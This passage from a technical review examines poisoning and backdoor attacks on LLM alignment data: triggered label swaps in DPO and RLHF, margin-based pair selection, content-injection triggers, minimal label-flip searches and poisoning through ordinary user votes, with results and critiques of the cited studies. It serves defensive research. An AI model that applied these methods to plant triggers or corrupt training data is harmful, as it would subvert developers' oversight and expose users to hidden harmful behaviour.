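Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested how much careful selection reduces the number of pairs an attacker must corrupt. They used the 42,537 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's dialogues and three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). To corrupt a pair, they added a trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels. The goal was a universal backdoor, which would make the model comply with harmful requests on any subject when the trigger is present.

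The attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt either at random or by influence. To choose by influence, the attacker first runs DPO on the clean data, calculates the margin m of every pair under the resulting model, and corrupts the pairs with the largest margins. This requires access to the whole dataset and to a model like the one the developer will train. Someone who publishes a dataset could meet those conditions, but an annotator who labels a few hundred pairs could not.

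The table gives the results after five epochs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to 200 triggered prompts from 1 to 5, where 3 means engaging with the request without due caution and 4 means including explicitly prohibited content. For Mistral and Gemma, a reward model trained on clean data measured how much more harmful the answers were with the trigger than without it.

| Corrupted pairs | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
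|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 0.08 | – | – |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

On Llama 2, corrupting 212 selected pairs had the same effect as corrupting about 1,700 random ones. The paper's headline figure of 0.5% comes from this comparison. On Mistral and Gemma, corrupting a selected 0.5% of pairs had about half the effect of corrupting a random 4%, and about 1% had to be selected and corrupted to match it. The ratings are also noisy, since Llama 2 scored lower with 5% random corruption than with 4%.

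Training time matters a great deal at the smallest shares. With 0.5% of selected pairs, Llama 2's rating was 2.09 after two epochs, 2.61 after three and 2.96 after four. At two epochs, a more typical length for a DPO run, random selection produced almost the same rating, 1.99. With 4% of selected pairs, the rating was already 4.18 after two epochs.

A smaller β made the backdoor stronger, as one would expect, because it lets the model move further from the reference model.

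It is less clear why selection helps so much. A swapped pair with a large margin gets nearly the maximum weight, but every pair starts training with half the maximum, so weighting alone could at most double its influence. Existing label errors probably matter too. Yeh and colleagues found that outside reward models mostly disagreed with the label on 39% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. If a third of the labels already favour the more harmful answer, swapping 212 random labels creates about 141 pairs that reward harm and 71 that reward harmlessness, so the trigger has the net effect of only 70 pairs. Pairs with large margins are more likely to have one clearly harmful and one clearly harmless answer.

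Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing which pairs to corrupt. They projected each pair's gradient onto the average gradient and corrupted the pairs with the largest projections. This worked better than choosing pairs at random but worse than ranking them by margin. Spreading the selected pairs across different subjects didn't help.

An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will use might select pairs with a different one. Among the top 0.5% of pairs (212 pairs), Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. The overlap doesn't show whether an attack would transfer, because a pair outside one model's top 212 may still be a good choice for attacking it, and the researchers didn't train one model on pairs selected with another.

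Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. On Mistral, corrupting 25% of the pairs, selected by margin, had about the same effect as corrupting 50% at random. A random attack with a trigger did significantly better than a selected attack without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider corrupting 25% impractical for a real attacker, so protecting the prompts from tampering is as important as protecting the labels.

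### How the effect varies between models and targets

Three models are too few to show whether some models are generally safer than others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 22 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on corrupted data and tested two kinds of attack.

In the first attack, called content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name or topic. A company or a political campaign might want this. The targets were Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration. The researchers took 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogues, added a trigger to each prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini work the target smoothly into the chosen answer. They did not change the rejected answers or the labels.

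The second attack, alignment deterioration, lowers one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger is present. Each answer in UltraFeedback has separate scores for four qualities, so an attacker can label the answer that is worse on one of them as chosen. Fu and colleagues did this to 5% of the pairs. They prioritized pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, where a swapped label is harder to notice.

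The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over four targets. For content injection, it gives the increase in the share of answers that mention the name, compared with a model trained on clean data. For deterioration, it gives the drop in a reward model's score. For scale, two models scored about 63 for helpfulness without a trigger in a related test.

| Model | Content injection, increase in mentions (points) | Deterioration, drop in score (points) |
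|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5, 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5, 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning and that the effect of size is mixed. This is right for content injection, but the pattern is more consistent for deterioration. In all six model families they tested at more than one size, the larger models lost more performance on average. This may be partly because the larger models performed better to begin with and so had more to lose.

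The attack's effect also varied widely between targets. On Llama-2-7B, it raised mentions of Trump by 96 points and mentions of Tesla by only 4. Among the four qualities, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, and honesty by no more than 12. Without the trigger, nearly all poisoned models scored within about 2 points of a cleanly trained one, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

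The choice of trigger mattered just as much. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, an ordinary conversational question produced an increase of 6 points, while an out-of-place word produced an increase of 97 points. In the simplified model, an ordinary phrase resembles text in clean prompts, so clean pairs partly counteract b.

Some backdoors were also activated by triggers that were not in the training data. In one test, every prompt stated the current year. Two earlier years appeared in clean pairs and two later ones in corrupted pairs. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for all the earlier years, 27 for the two years in the corrupted pairs, and 28 and 32 for the next two years, which were not in the training data. The model had learned something like "after a certain date" as the trigger, so a search for exact repeated phrases could miss it.

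To see how the effect grows with the amount of corruption, Fu and colleagues varied the corrupted share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the formula

log f = k · r + c

where f is the frequency of the target name, and k and c are constants. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, k is 154 and c is −7.36, so each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the frequency by about 4.7. For Phi-2, a smaller and more resistant model, the factor is 2.6.

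The researchers take this relationship as evidence that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model. But under the formula, corrupting 0.1% of the pairs would raise Qwen's mentions of Tesla only from 0.064% of answers to 0.074%. For a 5% share, the formula gives an impossible frequency of 140%. At 3% it gives 6%, while the main experiment measured an increase of 65 percentage points. These fits support, at most, the claim that the effect accelerates over the first few percentage points of corrupted data.

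Losses designed for random errors gave little protection. Fu and colleagues repeated the deterioration attack with several losses, using Llama-2-7B and Anthropic's dialogues. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO, 28.6 with rDPO and 22.7 with IPO. rDPO corrects for wrong labels scattered evenly among right ones, but in this attack every pair containing the trigger has its label reversed. On those pairs, the correction pushes the model harder towards the attacker's answer. IPO aims for a finite margin between the two answers, which may explain its smaller drop, but it also changed the model more when the trigger was absent.

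### A learned preference may not appear in the text

PoisonBench measured what models wrote, but a model can learn to rank the attacker's answer first and still rarely write anything like it. This happened in the DPO experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* described at the start, in which 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative stance towards AI. The next table compares how the models ranked the corrupted training pairs with what they wrote in response to new prompts about AI.

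| Model | Attacker's answer ranked first, before DPO | After DPO | Negative stance in new answers, before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning on corrupted data implanted behaviours far more reliably than DPO did. Across 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, with 2% to 10% of the data corrupted, the behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of triggered cases. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed from those used with DPO, and two of them had short, fixed answers.

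Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the attacker's answer directly, whereas DPO only has to widen the margin. Invented figures for one corrupted pair show how the margin can grow while the attacker's answer becomes less likely:

| | Log-probability, attacker's answer (chosen) | Log-probability, neutral answer (rejected) | Log-odds, chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −200 | −190 | −10 |
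| Model in training | −205 | −230 | 25 |

The log-odds have risen by 35, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 3.5 and the loss is only 0.03. The model now ranks the attacker's answer far above the neutral one, yet it is about 150 times less likely to write the attacker's answer than before training. Both answers have lost probability to other texts. Most of those texts may also be neutral, since the training pair penalized only one of the many ways to write a neutral answer.

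*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It also happens in ordinary DPO training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell on its test set.

The BenchDoor experiment doesn't establish that displacement caused the gap between rankings and behaviour. Memorization could also explain it, because the researchers measured rankings on training pairs but behaviour on new prompts. Measuring rankings on new pairs would separate the two explanations. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

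These low rates do not mean that DPO is safe. PoisonBench also used DPO, and corrupting only 3% of pairs raised mentions of Starbucks by 98 points on Qwen-1.5-14B. A negative stance may be harder to implant through comparisons than a name, because it has to shape a whole answer rather than add a few tokens. PoisonBench's results on Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 2 to 78 points depending on the name, so BenchDoor's 7% for the same model size and family is consistent with them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studies attacks by ordinary users, also found a small effect on open-ended text. After DPO on data with 10% corrupted pairs, 5% of answers contained the planted content.

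### Whether a separate reward model protects

An attack on the two-stage pipeline has to get through both stages, so the pipeline might seem safer than DPO. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested such an attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, before anyone had examined DPO in the same way. The attacker is a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated the attack on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the harmlessness data that Pathmanathan and colleagues later used.

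The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version scored the harmless answer higher than the harmful one when the prompt contained the trigger. The last column shows the results when the attacker corrupts only the pairs whose answers differ most in harmfulness, as judged by a clean reward model.

| Corrupted pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
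| None | 73.3% | – |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 73% and 75% throughout, so a developer who tested it on clean comparisons would not have noticed the poisoning. Selecting which pairs to corrupt, instead of corrupting random ones, made no consistent difference. This makes existing label errors a less likely explanation for why selection works in DPO, because they should have weakened random attacks on the reward model too.

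The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After PPO, the universal backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs were corrupted, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. PPO trains on answers that the language model writes itself, so the attacker can't supply the harmful text at this stage. The language model must happen to write something harmful in response to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it. This rarely happens when few prompts have a trigger. Corrupting more pairs helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into the PPO stage.

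This depends on the developer using the same prompts for reward model training and PPO, as Anthropic did. If the PPO prompts came from elsewhere, they wouldn't contain the trigger, and the model couldn't learn which responses the reward model scores highly when the trigger is present.

The attack could also work below the 5% threshold. With 3% of pairs corrupted, it worked if PPO ran for two epochs, though less strongly than with 5% and one epoch. It also worked at 3% if the attacker limited it to one harmful subject, but the backdoor then generalized poorly to others. Rando and Tramèr infer from the two-epoch result that the corrupted share matters more than the number of corrupted prompts seen. Despite an apparent conflict, their experiments don't directly contradict those of Souly and colleagues, because repeating the same prompts gives a model less to generalize from than adding new ones.

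A reward model can also make an attack stronger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer in all its answers, without a trigger. They added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and 3,500 to about 349,000 comparisons from Reddit. Some of the added pairs favoured an answer that mentioned the target in the desired tone over an ordinary rejected answer. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone.

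A reward model trained on clean helpfulness data scored the planted praise above the original chosen answer 31% of the time. With corrupted data, that rose to 95%. Training then used best-of-N sampling, a simpler alternative to PPO. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. After each round, it produced more of the kind of answer that the reward model scored highly, so the next round had more of them to select from.

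After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of answers mentioning the target showed a rising trend and reached at least 10%. In ten of the twelve combinations that used praise, the models mentioned the target in at least 95% of answers, even when it was irrelevant. Criticism was harder to implant, and in five combinations the target appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

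Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model already produced some of them before the reward model was used to select answers. Rando and Tramèr's PPO stage lacked this advantage. Every attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers.

When a clean reward model chose among the corrupted language models' answers, it seldom picked one with planted text until most of them contained it. A separate reward model can therefore act as a filter if its training data come from a different, trustworthy source, but it can amplify the attack if it is trained on the same corrupted pairs.

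### Comparing 0.5% for DPO with 4% for PPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% that DPO needed with at least 4% for PPO, which suggests that DPO is about eight times as easy to corrupt. But the 0.5% comes from selected pairs and the 4% from random ones. Arranged by how the attacker chose the pairs, the results look different:

| Choice of pairs | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
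| Random | 4–5% | 5% after one epoch of PPO, 3% after two |
| Selected with a clean model | 0.5–1% after five epochs | Tested at 3%, with no reported gain from selection |

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that DPO and PPO are about equally vulnerable when the corrupted pairs are chosen at random. They corrupted a random 10% of the pairs, then trained one model with DPO for two epochs and another with one epoch each of reward modelling and PPO. The two models performed similarly.

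DPO may still be more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who selects pairs carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage structure protects it from such attacks, but the evidence is thin. Rando and Tramèr tested selected pairs in the full pipeline at 3% of the data, so their result can't show what 0.5% or 1% would do after longer training. Five epochs over 212 pairs also expose a DPO model to about 1,060 corrupted examples, half as many as one epoch at 5%. A second epoch lowered PPO's threshold as well. The studies also measured success differently, so their thresholds would not match exactly even if the methods were equally vulnerable.

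Flipping carefully chosen labels may also work against reward models. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen by gradient or by distance, was enough to manipulate a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines mathematically how few labels an attacker needs to flip when flipping existing labels is the only change allowed.

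DPO isn't clearly the weaker method in theory either. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many fabricated pairs an attacker must add to bring a model close to a chosen target. Their results suggest that the further the target is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF. An attacker who wants a drastic change might therefore find DPO harder to corrupt. The analysis covers log-linear policies and linear rewards, and assumes the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, whereas real attackers are limited to answers that a person or a model can write.

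## How few flipped labels an attacker needs

A malicious annotator can often change only the labels, because other people or models wrote the prompts and answers. Experiments can show what a particular set of flips does to a particular model, but they can't prove that every smaller set would have failed. Such a proof is sometimes possible for log-linear policies, where training adjusts only the weights θ on fixed numerical features ψ(x, y) of each answer.

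### Every flip adds a fixed push

Write Δ = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) for the difference between the two answers' features, and θ₀ for the weights of the reference model. The normalizing terms cancel, so the margin is linear in θ. By the identity L(−m) = L(m) + m, flipping a label adds m to the pair's loss. This gives

m = β · Δ · (θ − θ₀)

change in gradient from one flip = gradient of m = β · Δ

The result does not contain θ, so a flip changes the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training. A flip removes the correct label's gradient term, which has weight σ(−m), and adds a term in the opposite direction with weight σ(m). These weights always sum to one, so the total change stays constant even though DPO gives a wrong label more weight as the model improves.

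Yang, Xu and Lai, in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use this property to turn a targeted attack into a selection problem. The attacker chooses target weights θ† and calculates g†, the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Training on the corrupted data will end at θ† if the gradient there is zero, so the attacker needs a set of pairs for which

sum of β · Δ over the flipped pairs = −g†

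The argument requires a loss with a single minimum, so the researchers add the term (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the DPO loss. This term pulls the weights back towards the reference model. If the pushes only nearly cancel g†, the trained weights end up close to θ†.

Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A lower bound on its size is much easier to get. If every feature vector has length at most 1, then Δ has length at most 2, and one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β. Therefore

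number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

Suppose there are two features, β is 0.1, and the attacker needs a total push of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The bound is 1 / 0.2 = 5 flips. The actual number depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

| Feature differences Δ in the dataset | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 7 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 14 |
| (2, 0) only | Impossible |

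### Why a smaller β can help the attacker

According to the bound, a smaller β should make a model harder to poison. Yang, Xu and Lai note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed g†. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made their backdoor stronger.

The explanation is that g† also changes with β. The clean pairs' gradients contain the same factor:

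g† = −β · (sum of σ(−m) · Δ over all pairs) + λ · (θ† − θ₀)

Here m is each pair's margin at the target. Dividing by 2β removes the factor β from the first term, so β affects that term only through the margins.

Suppose N pairs all have the same Δ, of length 2, and their clean labels all favour the better answer. An attacker wants to raise the log-odds of the worse answer by D, relative to the reference model. Without the λ term, the attacker must flip exactly N · σ(βD) labels. For D = 10, that is 99% of the labels at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.01. A smaller β reduces the number of flips needed because the same change in log-odds corresponds to a smaller margin, which takes fewer wrong labels to produce.

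The λ term works in the other direction, adding λD / (4β) to the number of flips an attacker needs. With 10,000 pairs and λ = 1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this addition from 25 flips to 250, but it reduces the number needed to overcome the clean pairs by about 2,060. A smaller β therefore protects the model only if the pull towards the reference outweighs the clean data. The standard DPO loss has no λ term, although stopping early can have a similar effect.

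When the flipped pairs contain a trigger, clean pairs do little to counteract them. A smaller β then helps the attacker because the same margin moves the model further from the reference model.

### Searching for flips and ruling them out

Yang, Xu and Lai propose two ways to choose which labels to flip. Their lattice attack can use each pair's push a whole number of times, and looks for a combination that adds up to nearly the required total, with a penalty for each use. Their greedy attack repeatedly flips the pair whose push best matches the direction of what remains of the total, up to a fixed number of flips.

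With a heavy penalty, the lattice attack's best combination is guaranteed to use no pair twice, which matters because a label can be flipped only once. The guarantee that the best combination is the smallest successful set requires a light penalty. The researchers prove that no single penalty provides both guarantees for every dataset. In their simulated data, the smallest-set guarantee held below a penalty of 0.68, while the guarantee against repeats began only at 1.69. The attack still found nearly all the right flips at light penalties, so the 1.69 threshold is stricter than necessary.

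Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two pairs' pushes. If all pushes are equally long and the coherence is below 1/(2K − 1), the greedy attack is guaranteed to find a successful set of K flips whenever one exists. For ten flips, the threshold is about 0.053.

Coherence also appears in a certificate that no attack of a given size can succeed, whatever the search method. Let B be the length of the longest push and μ the coherence. No set of K flips can bring the gradient at θ† within δ of zero if

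(‖g†‖ − δ)² > B² · (K + μ · K · (K − 1))

Pushes in different directions add up slowly. If K pushes are at right angles, their sum is only √K times as long as one of them. For a required push of length 1, with B = 0.2 and δ = 0, the certificate gives these minimum numbers of flips:

| Coherence μ | Minimum number of flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.807 | 6 |
| 0.263 | 9 |
| 0 | 25 |

The two middle values come from subsets of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by votes. A certificate covers only one target θ†. An attacker who would accept any model that praises a certain brand has many possible targets, and a developer would have to rule out each of them.

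The researchers tested both attacks on SHP. They converted the comments into features with DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a log-linear policy on 20,000 pairs at β = 1. They then drew seven pairs at random from a subset of 50, added up their pushes and used the total as the target. Both attacks identified all seven pairs, the lattice attack in 0.7 seconds and the greedy one in 0.14 milliseconds. The policy retrained on the flipped labels was 0.224 away from the clean policy, measured by the total difference in answer probabilities. The researchers contrast this with its distance of about 0.012 from the target policy. But the distance from the target policy changed little even at penalties where the lattice attack missed the planted flips, so it is weak evidence that the attack worked.

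In a larger test with ten planted flips among 401 pairs, the greedy attack found more of them when coherence was 0.263 than when it was 0.807. When many pushes are similar, the search picks other pairs in place of the planted ones. A real attacker can use any pairs that work and may need fewer of them when the pushes are similar, so the result doesn't mean that low coherence makes a dataset more vulnerable.

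These tests show that the searches work when a small solution exists, but not how many flips would make a model harmful, because the targets were random and constructed to be reachable. The seven flips were 14% of the labels in their subset. The longest push in the SHP data was 3.47, above the limit of 2 used in the simple bound at β = 1, so a bound for this dataset has to divide by 3.47 instead of 2.

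Corrections designed for random flips gave little protection in PoisonBench, and they can also fail against flips chosen greedily. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes trimming suspicious pairs, reports that a noise-corrected DPO loss did well under random flips but not under the greedy attack.

### The same effect from fewer flips

An attacker who already has a working set of flips can look for a smaller set with the same effect. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They use the fact that, when the features are fixed, labels affect the trained reward only through one sum per feature. A dataset with 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features has 100,000 labels but only 4,000 sums, so many different sets of flips produce the same model.

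Their method looks for the fewest flips that keep the total push of an existing attack. It first allows fractional flips, as if several annotators had labelled each pair and only some had lied. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve. The method then rounds the result to whole labels. In simulations, it needed fewer flips than the original attack once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

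Kusaka and colleagues then tested the method on language models trained with DPO for three epochs. They started from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make the model's answers longer. The table shows how many fewer labels the method flipped on two datasets, and how much longer the answers became on HH-RLHF.

| Model | Flips saved, PKU-SafeRLHF | Flips saved, HH-RLHF | Added length, original attack (HH-RLHF) | Added length, reduced attack (HH-RLHF) |
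|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.2% | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

HH-RLHF has about 161,000 pairs, so the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels and the reduced attacks flipped between 5,600 and 6,400. The reduced attacks were also weaker on this dataset, which may account for some of the reduction in flips. A fairer comparison would limit the original attack to the same number of flips. The smaller reductions on PKU-SafeRLHF are more convincing because the answers lengthened about as much as under the original attack, or more.

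The method did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs. Different sets of flips then generally have different totals, so no smaller set can replace the original. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features can't reduce the number of flips an attack needs, as long as training doesn't change the features. If it does, the theoretical minimum can be far lower, but they consider that worst case too pessimistic to guide defenders.

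### A fixed number or a fixed share

The number of flips an attacker needs, N · σ(βD), grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, N. An attacker who adds pairs instead of flipping them needs more, because all the correct labels remain. With β = 0.1 and D = 10, the attacker must either flip 73% of the existing labels or add about 2.7 copies with the opposite label for every clean pair.

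Nika and colleagues analysed added pairs more generally. They prove that a number proportional to Nβ + λ is enough, where N is the size of the clean dataset. Their lower bound behaves differently. Apart from rounding, it is

added pairs ≥ (λ / 0.28) · (‖θ† − θ₀‖ − tolerance)² − N

The constant 0.28 reflects a limit on how much one supporting pair can help, because the pair's DPO weight shrinks as the model approaches the target. The bound subtracts N because the clean pairs may already support the target. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and negligible tolerance, it requires about 360 pairs in total, so it is uninformative for datasets larger than that. The theorems show that a number of attacker pairs proportional to the size of the dataset is sufficient. They do not show that the attacker needs that many, although Yang, Xu and Lai cite this work as showing so.

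Souly and colleagues found the opposite pattern in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and found that increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

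This is largely because the clean fine-tuning examples they added were harmless instructions, which have little bearing on how the model should answer a harmful request with a trigger. There were always as many relevant clean examples, which paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, as poisoned ones.

For the same reason, the number of flipped labels an attacker needs in preference data should either grow with the dataset or stay the same. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs concern jewellery, and the attacker wants to reverse the model's preference only on that subject. If those pairs all push the model in the same direction, 51 flips are enough. If the developer collects ten times as much data with the same mix of subjects, the attacker needs 501. If all the new pairs concern other subjects and share few features with the jewellery pairs, 51 are still enough.

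A trigger is the extreme case, because clean pairs don't contain it. But an attacker who controls only labels can't add a trigger to the data, and if no pair contains it, flipping labels can't change the weight on that feature. An attacker limited to a fixed number of examples therefore needs either the ability to edit prompts or a subject that is already rare in the data.

When the clean pairs don't counteract the flipped ones, the number of flipped labels needed in the log-linear theory comes entirely from the λ term, which doesn't depend on N. Real training also requires a minimum number, because a model needs enough examples to learn the trigger as a general rule.

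More clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned the name.

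Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model learns to associate the behaviour mostly with the task. Clean examples of the same task teach it that the behaviour depends on the name. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another experiment, archaic bird names made a model write like someone from the 19th century. This style appeared in 77% of triggered answers when the mixture contained 600 poisoned examples, and in 8% when a mixture of the same size contained 100.

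General damage seems more likely than a backdoor to depend on the share of data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. But they compared models at matched training budgets, so the share and the number of poisoned examples rose together. PoisonBench has the same limitation for preference pairs, since it varied the corrupted share without holding the number of corrupted pairs fixed.

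### What does not carry over to full networks

In a neural network, flipping a label still changes the gradient by exactly β · (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)). But this vector changes as the network learns, so the vectors an attacker calculates at the target model differ from those that affect the model as it trains toward that target. Calculating them also takes a separate backward pass for every pair.

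An attacker may still find flips that make the gradient zero at θ†. This guarantees success for a log-linear policy with the λ term, but not for a network, whose loss can have many points with zero gradient. Training that starts at the reference model may stop at a different one. A small remaining gradient also doesn't guarantee that the trained model is close to the target.

The certificates are even weaker for neural networks. They rule out a zero gradient at one setting of the weights, but a network can produce almost the same text with many different settings. The limit of 2β per flip also no longer holds, because a network's gradients aren't bounded the way the theory's features are. A developer therefore can't use ‖g†‖ / (2β) as the number of flipped labels that a language model will tolerate.

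The log-linear approximation can still help an attacker. Kusaka and colleagues treated the starting model's features as fixed when they calculated how many fewer labels they needed to flip. They then trained the whole network, and the answers still became longer.

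## Poisoning through correct labels and ordinary user feedback

A careful reader of the dataset could object to reversed labels and planted answers. Some attackers instead use labels that the same reader would accept. Others work without editing the dataset, by voting on a chatbot's replies as any user can.

### Votes from an ordinary account

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, has only a user account. They write prompts and vote on the replies, and the provider later trains on those votes. The attacker wants the model to assert something false, such as the existence of an invented animal, but they can upvote the false claim only after the model has written it.

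The attack works best with prompts to which the model gives the false answer about half the time. Suppose the reply is either the false claim, with probability p, or a true statement. An upvote raises the log-odds of the false claim by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so it has little effect when the claim is already near-certain. The attacker can upvote the claim only when it appears, which happens in a share p of replies, so the average increase per reply is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

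The same arithmetic applies to DPO for a different reason. A preference pair needs one reply of each kind, and two sampled replies differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50% and falls to about 2% when p is 1%. The paper instead attributes the effect to choosing prompts whose implicit reward starts near zero. That can't explain why some prompts work better than others, because every answer's implicit reward is zero before training.

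In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They first gave the attacker direct access to the data to find an upper limit, then restricted the attacker to prompts and votes. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between a false statement and a true one.

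| Training and attacker | Planted content | False option chosen, before | After | Planted content in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, direct access | False claims | – | 97% | 93% |
| KTO, user access | Invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Little or none |
| KTO, user access | False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or none |
| KTO, user access | Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |
| DPO, user access | Invented animal | – | 11% | 5% |

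The 65% comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence, which probably helped the model connect the claim with that question. The model's score on a short version of a standard knowledge test, used as a measure of general ability, barely changed.

When attackers had user access, the model often picked the false statement from a list but did not state it unprompted. On open questions about the invented animal and the financial news, it reverted to its ordinary answers at every dataset size from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. Planted content appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where it was in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to implant. The researchers suggest this is because the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely.

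The researchers call the DPO result comparable to KTO's and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the loss, but their numbers support this only weakly. It is unclear whether DPO's 11% is the final rate or the rise from the starting model, but either way it is far below KTO's 51%. On open questions, both methods had small effects. The researchers also tested only one DPO configuration, with settings matched to KTO's where possible, so other settings might have given a stronger or weaker result.

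Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack under KTO. In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73% when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. The researchers' explanation, which also applies to triggers, is that the ordinary examples don't counteract the planted behaviour.

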